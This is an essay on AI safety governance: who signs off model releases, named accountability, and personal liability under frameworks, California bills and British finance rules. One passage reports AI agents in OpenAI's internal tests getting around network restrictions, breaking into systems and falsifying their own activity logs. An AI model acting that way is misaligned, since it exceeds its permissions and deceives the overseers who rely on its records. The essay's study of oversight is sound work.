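# Named accountability and limits on personal liability in AI safety assessment

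## What safety sign-off is and what a signer can be held liable for

Safety sign-off is the step at which a named person, the signer, approves or refuses a release, deployment or change on safety grounds. The tests, documents and reviews that come before the decision make up the safety assessment. Aircraft makers, drug companies and banks have long worked under versions of sign-off, and companies that build advanced AI now have their own, based mostly on internal policy and to a small extent on law.

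A signature makes a decision final and establishes in advance who will have to explain it if it goes badly. It can also include an attestation, a signed statement that certain facts are true or that someone took certain steps. An attestation is a weaker claim than an approval, because a person can truthfully attest that a test took place without having a view on whether the system is safe.

### From test results to a signature

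Many sign-off decisions centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a current general-purpose model. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of red lines set by experts. The evidence consists of test reports, forecasts and the findings of outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The case covers one way of giving people access to the model and leaves a margin for about a year of improvement, after which the developer has to write a new one. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since readers of a safety case are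 supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues outline an internal process in which one team writes the safety case, a separate team reviews it and the company's leadership decides. They concede that safety cases have little empirical evidence behind them, although most practitioners think they work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

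A real release follows a similar but less tidy process. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) described how it assessed a new model it was releasing in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Staff tested several snapshots of the model taken during training. They collected automated test scores, reports from outside experts and the results of uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Specialists wrote up the findings, and colleagues commented on them. The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, who determined how the new model changed the company's existing risk assessment.

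One question the tests did not settle was whether the model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It added filters that pass requests for frontier biology research to an older model. Someone had to decide that this was enough, because no test score could establish it.

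Companies differ in who makes that decision. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's periodic risk reports and the deployment plans that follow from them. They then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and a separate oversight trust. Both bodies must also approve, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less specific about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which could mean almost anyone senior. Leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

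### Answering for a decision and paying for it

A fictional developer makes 6 major model releases and 300 smaller changes a year, and one executive signs for all of them. A smaller change might be rewritten standing instructions for the model, permission to use a new tool, or a looser filter. Suppose she approves a looser filter, and a criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that wrecks thousands of machines.

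Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision, whether or not a penalty can follow. A signer is answerable if, for example, she has to reply when the board asks why she thought a change was safe. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the duty to answer such "why" questions as a form of responsibility separate from culpability, because people often ask them without intending to blame anyone. Accountability is answerability together with the possibility of consequences. The signer is accountable if the board can also act on a poor answer, for instance by taking away her authority to approve releases.

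Meanwhile the owners of the wrecked machines sue the developer. This is company liability, where the organisation is legally responsible. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss a nearly identical case, in which a company releases a system without checking carefully for misuse and someone builds a worm with it. They think it plausible that the company would owe damages under existing US tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Personal liability applies when the law holds the executive herself responsible, for example when a regulator fines her by name.

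Answerability, or having to explain a decision, can exist without liability to pay for the resulting harm, and vice versa. Anthropic's policy mainly provides for answerability. The company also promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a report of non-compliance proves true, but that would not apply to an officer who followed every step and judged badly.

### Forms of personal liability

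Damages are the money that a civil court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the people harmed, so they require an injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but has not committed the civil wrong of negligence. Likewise, nobody has a claim over a careless approval that causes no injury. Choi also notes that employers share liability for their employees' negligence on the job, so a claimant will normally sue the company, which has more money.

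A regulator can fine someone for breaking a rule even if no one was harmed. A professional ban stops a person from holding certain posts, for a time or for life, and is the one civil sanction whose main harm an employer cannot reimburse. Criminal punishment, which can include prison, usually requires a higher standard of proof and a more culpable state of mind. Dismissal is an employer's decision, so it is strictly a matter of accountability more than of legal liability, but it is still a risk for the signer. It can come within days, long before a court or regulator has established whether she did anything wrong.

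Most of these sanctions depend on how much fault the law demands. The looser filter can illustrate all four degrees.

| Degree of fault | What the law asks | The executive's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Did the activity cause the harm? Care is no defence. | She ordered every sensible test and is liable anyway. |
| Negligence | Did she fall short of the care the law expects? | She never asked for a misuse test that a careful signer would have wanted. |
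| Recklessness | Did she knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk? | Her staff warned her about worms, and she signed to keep a launch date. |
| Intent | Did she mean the harm, or know it was practically certain? | She wanted the worm to spread. |

Negligence is the default in US civil law, but it is not yet clear exactly what it requires of an AI developer. Courts usually ask what a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have done, and following common practice is not always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Choi suggests that AI may fit better under the "customary care" standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, which tolerates competing schools of thought and condemns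 only departures from established practice. If every laboratory tests too little, a court applying reasonable care could fault a signer for doing the same, whereas customary care would probably protect her unless the practice was obviously unacceptable. British financial regulators apply a related test, "reasonable steps", to senior managers.

Strict liability suits companies better than people. US courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to be slow to add AI to the list. Strict liability is attractive because it pushes whoever knows most about a risk to use that knowledge, but Choi objects that it merely punishes developers if they do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. The objection is stronger when the rule is applied to an individual, who cannot raise prices to cover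 the risk or spread a loss over thousands of customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that damages cannot deter a company from harms larger than its total worth, and an executive would reach that limit with much smaller harms. Since personal liability will never compensate many victims, the case for it has to rest on its effect on a signer's attention and willingness to refuse.

### When nobody answers

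Sign-off can fail because of "the problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects blaming only individuals, because the blame falls on people who could not have prevented the outcome. It also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did.

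Under Thompson's own test, a person is responsible if her act or omission helped cause the outcome and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He then narrows the excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone in the chain could say the same, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she could not have foreseen the particular one. A rush to finish a job, for example, makes safety lapses more likely. "I had no choice" usually means only that all the choices were unpleasant. Thompson admits that even with these narrower excuses, the individuals' combined faults may look small beside the damage. He proposes appointing specific overseers beforehand with a duty to watch for and correct defects in the organisation, so that it is clear whom to blame if they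 neglect it.

OpenAI offers a recent example of how responsibility for safety assessment can be spread across more people. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganisation in July 2026 that gave biological risk and cyber risk separate owners in existing teams and left no single team with an overview of the risks. Each risk may well have a clearer owner now, but a release decision concerns all the risks together. When OpenAI slowed its next model in August over the model's cyber capabilities, the company did not say who had made the decision.

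Machines that learn may make it even harder to assign responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, and that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. A manual cannot do this for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the user did not command it, so Matthias concludes that there is a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed.

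Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning, though they agree that opaque systems make the problem worse. Choi argues from the law that a developer who could not foresee the exact harm is probably still responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, so long as harm of that general kind was foreseeable. This seems to be the better argument for sign-off, because the executive is signing for the decision to release the model with the safeguards it has, rather than for everything the model will ever do. She controls that decision even if the model's behaviour surprises everyone. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This leaves a gap only for harm that no competent assessment would have anticipated.

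### When the wrong person answers

A regime can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little power over the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the system's reputation.

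Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had declined for weeks to shut down the reactor to fix a pipe that kept clogging, and had staff take shortcuts when testing valves. Newspapers nonetheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators. A presidential commission described the systemic faults but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish sees the same pattern in automated driving, where the safety driver in a fatal 2018 Uber crash faced possible manslaughter charges.

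These people were at the bottom of a hierarchy, but an executive who approves releases is not. She has staff, a salary that reflects the risk and, on paper, the power to say no. Her position is comparable to theirs only to the extent that she can't use that power in practice. If the launch date is fixed before she gets the file, or if she has an hour to review evidence that took a team a month to produce, she resembles the operator in front of a misleading gauge. Each of the two failures can also make the other worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, note that when nobody can legitimately be blamed, the wish for a scapegoat may grow, and the person whose name is on the form is an easy choice.

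### What happens as the decisions multiply

As a sign-off regime scales, there are more systems to assess, each system changes more often, and there is less time for each decision. All of this is already visible at Anthropic, which published four system cards, the documents that report its pre-release tests, in about three months. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, was followed by the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. The first of the four runs to 319 pages. In the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reader of these documents, who had no release depending on the review, admits to skipping parts of it.

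Major releases come with a card, but smaller changes often don't, even though they can alter what the signer approved. By 11 June, Anthropic had already revised the behaviour of one of Fable 5's new safeguards and had to correct the card to match. A safety case holds only within its stated scope, so each such change may take the system outside what the old argument covers. At the fictional developer, the same executive has to judge this for 300 smaller changes a year, including the looser filter that let the worm through, on top of the six major releases.

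## Choosing and naming the person who decides

Before one person can answer for a release, the company has to decide who that person is, whether anyone shares the decision and who outside the company learns the name. It also has to give that person enough power for the choice to matter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an AI system only if they have information, authority, independence and time. For an employee who signs off on releases, independence mostly means being able to refuse one without losing her job.

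### What a signer needs

The executive at the fictional developer needs to see the test results and the objections to a change, because a summary from the team that wants to launch it may leave out problems. People elsewhere in a company can also have important information for months before it reaches the person who decides. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anyone who signed off on further tests in June would not have known about the traffic their colleagues had already seen.

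Authority to refuse means a release stops when the signer says no, without her having to persuade anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where the controller polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A right to recommend a delay is much weaker. If the chief executive can overrule the signer, the chief executive is the one deciding and should be named as the signer instead.

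Time is harder to guarantee, because a launch date puts pressure on every step before it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They also want developers to commit in advance to a rule on what the checkers must finish before the next step. They warn that companies will game both figures and that a long review can still be a bad one. The rule is probably more useful to a signer than the figures, since she can point to it when someone asks her to sign early.

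Toyota's factories offer a well-known model for protection from dismissal. Any worker there can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. An executive can't have quite the same protection, because a company must be able to remove a signer who does the job badly. It could instead require a board vote or notice to a regulator before dismissing her. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company must not be able to erase the trail of a decision by replacing the person who made it.

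### Individual or committee, executive or expert

A committee can bring together people who understand biology, cyber security and the model, and eight people are harder to pressure than one. But it recreates the problem of many hands, since each member can later say that the others seemed satisfied. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the owner of a decision be "not a committee, function, or title, but a person with defined authority". A company can keep most of a committee's benefit by having it advise in writing before one person decides. If the committee itself decides, no individual has to answer for the decision unless the minutes record how each member voted.

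The choice between an executive and a technical expert is less clear-cut. An executive can delay a launch and pay for more tests, but she is often also responsible for revenue and may not be able to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. An expert can tell the difference, but may rank below the people who want to launch.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the division that the Code recommends, a committee of the board or another independent body handles oversight. Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, have ownership, which means they manage those risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk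 officer, supports and monitors that work and must not run any of those activities. Someone like the head of internal audit provides assurance that the process works. A company that follows this division can presume that it has met the commitment, but it may choose another that suits its structure. Signatories also promise these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The owners of the risk have a commercial interest in the release, and a colleague without that interest watches them. Neither has to sign for a particular release, and the Code has no rule for who prevails if they disagree. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company frameworks based on the Code. Companies that fill in its "Risk responsibility" section will at least have to write down who does what.

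### One signer or two, and who learns the name

A second signature makes most sense when nobody can undo a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which require two officers to turn keys at the same moment, with the keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. The researchers would require the same two-person approval before anyone lets an AI system act faster than people can respond.

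The drawback of requiring two signatures is that each signer may rely on the other to have read the difficult parts. Dividing the subject matter between them reduces this risk. At the fictional developer, a technical expert could sign that the tests support the claims made for the model, and the executive could sign that the remaining risk is acceptable. The looser filter is a borderline case for two signatures, because the company can restore the old filter in minutes but cannot undo an attack that happens in the meantime. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a much clearer case because no company can recall them.

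Publishing the signer's name gives her a reputation to protect outside the company and makes it harder to change the record later of who was responsible. It also gives angry customers and lobbyists someone to target. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a public map of who holds which powers "also shows where to apply pressure". They would publish the name of whoever owns a decision, but so that junior employees can object without suffering for it, they would give the names of those who challenged it only to an outside supervisor. In their scheme, that supervisor would eventually have the power to stop a release.

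Other fields tend to publish the name. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named bank executives answerable to regulators, and a public register lists them. Several countries also require audit partners to sign in their own names. A regulator that knows the name can already impose a fine or a ban, so publication mainly adds reputational pressure. That is probably worth having for six major releases a year, but less so for 300 smaller changes.

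### Who decides at four AI companies

Anthropic comes closest to having a designated signer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk reports jointly with the chief executive. The officer also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts and decides how to interpret the policy. Risk reports come out every three to six months, not with every model, so the officer's own approval matters more for a release between reports. The policy refers only to the role, but Anthropic announced in October 2024 that co-founder Jared Kaplan would fill it.

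Two signatures are a safeguard only if either person can block a release. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an officer on the staff make "the ultimate determination" together, but there is no rule for disagreements, and a chief executive normally outranks such an officer. The policy's governance rules also set no terms for appointing or dismissing the officer. They do include a promise of protection from retaliation for staff who report possible breaches, and they require that at least one board member receive reports about the officer's conduct. At least 200 employees see the final risk report without redactions, so many people who didn't draft it can criticize it.

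The two signers also propose changes to the rules they work under. The board approves the changes after consulting the company's oversight trust, and five versions of the rules took effect between February and July 2026. Under a change made in April, the trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". The Safety Advisory Group, which advises this person, has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it, and the appendix says the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. The person who decides therefore has ample authority, but specialists who object have no power to refuse.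 Because the chief executive can delegate the decision, an outsider can't tell from the framework who accepted the risk of a particular release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's rules and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk. The framework identifies which entity a regulator should contact, but it makes no individual the owner of any risk. The earlier Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers deployment decisions. OpenAI still relied on it in September 2026, when it classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities in *Path to Astra*. By then a new version was already in preparation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach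 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind decides by committee. Its Launch Review forum "approves model releases" (Google, 2026), while applications built on the models go through separate reviews. A council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements these forums. An outsider cannot tell from these arrangements who would have to justify a particular release. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a section on governance, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the section as "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

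Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, "or their delegates". These people could be senior enough to refuse a release. But because there are several officers and an unspecified number of delegates, nobody can know in advance who will decide on a release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar vagueness across the industry. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave relevant quotations and reasons for each score. The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, oversight and audit, was 20%. A company that copied the other developers' best practices would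 have scored 75%.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The researchers also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. One member of the team also led the work the criteria come from. The test for a risk officer is narrower than the question of who decides, since a company whose chief executive makes every decision could score zero. The gap between 20% and 75% is still informative because it was the widest of the four areas in the study, even though governance is the area where developers can most easily copy older industries.

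Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague about who is responsible. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a commitment is hard to violate if it doesn't specify who must carry it out.

### A record for each decision

A role in a policy does not show who took a particular decision or what that person knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record for this purpose, which the company would write before it acts and complete once the results are known. It has five entries. For the looser filter at the fictional developer, they might look like this:

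| Entry | The looser filter |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The misuse-testing team, by name, with its results attached |
| Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said | A security researcher, who wrote that the change would help people build worms |
| Who decided | The executive, who answered the objection in writing |
| Whether anyone could still stop and undo it | Engineers could restore the old filter within minutes, but could not undo an attack |
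| What happened afterwards | A criminal used the model to write a worm |

The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. The outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see only a summary showing that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company could withhold parts of the summary only for a stated reason and period, and it could never hide the record's existence.

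A release is the last of many decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, often make the release inevitable, so the record would have to cover them too. But that would take a lot of work. The fictional developer makes 300 smaller changes a year, with several decisions behind each, so someone there would be writing records every day.

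Some decisions keep taking effect long after anyone has thought about them. For example, an employee might set up an AI agent to read customer complaints every night and issue refunds, then move to another job while the agent keeps running. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting every such agent on a register, with a named owner and a one-line purpose in the owner's words. Each agent would get only the permissions that purpose needs, and it would stop on an expiry date unless someone renewed it. A separate system would log each agent's actions, because agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs.

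The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. The survey was done for a vendor of control tools, and the paper treats its figures as rough. The expiry date looks like the most valuable part of the register, because without it an agent keeps running after its owner leaves, however carefully the owner filled in the other entries.

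Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." The signer would then be answerable but not accountable, because accountability requires consequences. These include corrections and changes in the organisation as well as sanctions. A record can also mislead if the company adds objections after the decision, because they appear to have been considered even though they were added too late to change anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge rather than the releases that somebody stopped.

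The scheme is an untested proposal. It is supported by governance theory and fifty older mechanisms, ranging from football referees to stock-exchange circuit breakers. The paper offers these mechanisms as illustrations, not as evidence that they would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### The Qualified Person and the Clinical Safety Officer

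Medicines and health software have had named signers for years. In the EU, every company with a licence to manufacture medicines must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. Under the EU medicines directive of 2001, this person needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject and usually at least two years of practical experience. For each batch, she certifies in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The company may not release the batch for sale without that certificate, so she can block the release by refusing to certify it.

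The Qualified Person has some protection against being dismissed for holding back a batch, because the company must tell the authorities immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. However, member states may suspend her once they open proceedings against her for neglecting her duties. EU guidance lets her rely on the company's quality system and on confirmations from other Qualified Persons instead of repeating every test herself, as long as she has good grounds for trusting them.

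But she decides only whether a batch matches what a regulator has already approved as safe and effective enough to sell. Her role doesn't allow her to refuse a sound batch on the grounds that the drug does more harm than good. An AI signer usually has to judge the design too, without an official specification to compare it with. A Qualified Person would therefore be a better model for the 300 smaller changes than for the six major releases, provided the safety case for each release made clear which later changes it covered.

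The Clinical Safety Officer in the English NHS has a task closer to that of an AI signer. NHS standard DCB0129 requires companies that make health software to appoint one, and DCB0160 requires the same of hospitals and other organisations that use it. The officer must be a currently registered clinician who knows risk management. She approves the hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, and the clinical safety case report, which sets out why the remaining risks are acceptable.

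She can refuse to approve either document, and an organisation that went ahead anyway would breach the standard. However, senior management authorises the release and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. Her refusal is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't automatically stop a release the way a missing batch certificate does. The standards also don't require an employer to tell a regulator that it has replaced her.

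Her independence comes partly from her registration as a doctor or nurse, which she puts at risk if she approves something she believes to be unsafe, whatever her employer wants. Two officers also review the same software, one at the manufacturer and one at the hospital, and the hospital's officer gains nothing from the sale. AI safety staff have no comparable registration, and most customers of an AI developer have no safety officer of their own. A developer that copied the role without these safeguards would have an expert whose objections managers could override, which is roughly the position of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

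## What the signer attests to and what counts as fault

Once a company has named its signer, the words above her signature largely determine what she can be blamed for. She may promise that the statements in the file are true, that the company took the proper steps, or that the system is safe. For the looser filter at the fictional developer, the promises might look like this:

| What she promises | What she might sign | How the promise could fail |
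|---|---|---|
| True statements | "The misuse team ran these tests on this version, and the attached results are complete." | Someone left out a bad result. |
| Proper steps | "We tested the change and answered objections as a careful developer would." | The results are complete, but nobody tested whether the model would help write worms. |
| Safety | "The model is safe to release with the looser filter." | The company tested for worms as well as anyone could, and a criminal got one anyway. |

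The signer's exposure grows from the top of the table to the bottom. She can check most statements about test results before she signs. Whether the steps were proper depends on a standard that a court may not define until afterwards, and whether the model is safe depends partly on people she will never meet. If she promised that the steps were proper, she can still be liable even though her file is honest. If she promised that the model is safe, she can be liable even though she was both honest and careful.

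Small changes in wording can change what the signer promises. "I believe the remaining risk is acceptable" is a statement about her own opinion, even though it sounds like a promise of safety. The US Supreme Court considered such statements in *Omnicare* (2015), where a company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how she reached it. The ruling concerns securities law, so it is only an analogy here. By its logic, the executive could honestly misjudge the filter without having lied, but she could not hide that a security researcher had warned her about worms.

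### California's perjury clause

California came close to making AI executives criminally liable for false certifications. The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to certify each year that they were complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury and submit it to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

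A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, also under penalty of perjury, that a planned model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer whose certification was wrong but made in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

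The officer had to certify some facts each year, such as whether the company could shut the model down quickly. Other parts of the certification were closer to a promise of safety, because the company's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk. The bill defined reasonable assurance as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty", but the officer would still have had to judge whether the protocol met that standard and swear to it.

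A conviction for perjury in California requires proof that the person wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. Opponents of the state's AI safety bill focused on the threat of prison. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejects this reading. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied to critics that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harm caused by a model were not perjury. Prosecutors also seldom bring perjury charges, because intent is so hard to prove.

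Wiener was right about the law, but some of the worry was reasonable. Brookings notes that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor would use the clause aggressively, and an investigation can do a lot of damage even without charges. The clause might also have discouraged candour. A careful company writes down its doubts before a release, and a prosecutor could quote those doubts as evidence that the officer knew her certificate was false. But Brookings allows that a deliberate lie about protection against mass casualties might deserve criminal punishment, even if convictions were rare.

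Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of a group that supported the bill, sets out the changes. "Certifications" became "statements of compliance", which an officer still had to sign and developers would send to the state's attorney general. The existing law on false documents would apply to these statements. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

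Brookings doubts that dropping the perjury provision made much difference, and regards another amendment as the most significant. Before that amendment, the bill would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before anyone was harmed. The amendment, which Anthropic had requested, would have made the attorney general wait until critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The bill still required developers to take proper steps, but a developer that neglected this duty could have avoided a penalty until then.

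Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. The veto is therefore little evidence for or against requiring a sworn signature, and because the bill never became law, there was no chance to see how executives would have behaved under that requirement.

### Honest statements and reasonable ones

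California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and doesn't require an officer's signature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill shortly before it passed. According to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also be truthful about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

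That exemption is narrower than the protection an honest person has against a perjury charge. Suppose the executive has not looked at the test results but sincerely tells the public that the looser filter creates no serious risk. She has not committed perjury, because she believed what she said. Her company could still break SB 53, because the statement was not reasonable. The penalty is much milder, though. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the largest developers.

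The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company responsible for self-driving vehicles to nominate an individual to answer for the safety information it gives the government. If the company gives false or misleading information, or withholds information it should have disclosed, both the company and the nominated individual can be guilty of a crime. The individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. A more serious offence applies if death or serious injury follows.

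The nominated individual therefore promises to take care that the government gets truthful information about the car, not that the car will never crash. A death can increase the punishment, but a crash alone does not make her guilty if the information was complete and accurate. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how much checking the courts will expect.

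These rules would treat the same false figure differently. An engineer at the fictional developer drops some failed runs from a test, so the executive receives a file showing that the filter blocked 99% of worm requests instead of 90%. The executive signs without knowing this. Under the perjury clause, she would be innocent. Under SB 53, the company would be exempt if it was reasonable to rely on the figure. Under a rule like the British one, she would have to explain what she had done to catch such omissions, such as having someone outside the team compare the summary with the raw logs. The British-style rule seems the most useful for a signer who depends on other people's work, because it excuses her ignorance only if she tried to avoid it.

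### Reasonable steps in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is the most developed example of a promise to take proper steps. It began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers most financial firms. Curvestone, a software vendor, describes how it works. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, approves named people for senior roles. Each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business she oversees. She has a "duty of responsibility" to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in those parts, and she must follow conduct rules herself.

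When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can find a manager at fault only if it shows that she was responsible for the activity at the time and failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally passed a rule that would have put the manager at fault unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that rule in 2016 before it took effect.

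The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody can establish what the executive at the fictional developer read before approving the filter, the side that bears the burden loses. A regime that leaves the burden with the regulator therefore needs a separate duty to keep decision records, or a manager could benefit from having written nothing down.

Under its guidance, the FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known, how complex the business was and how she supervised the people she delegated to. The guidance also rules out judging her with hindsight. This rule is meant to prevent outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly.

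The case of the bank TSB comes close to the situation of an AI signer. In 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. It did not fault him simply because the platform had failed. An AI executive who accepts a testing team's claim that a model is ready, without asking what evidence supports it, would be open to similar criticism.

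In finance, the duty of responsibility requires managers to prevent breaches of a large rulebook, which defines what counts as a breach. AI developers have far fewer rules to break. A regulator could tie a similar duty to the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, but while those frameworks stay vague, few actions would clearly count as breaches that the signer had to prevent.

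### The same duty when AI makes the decisions

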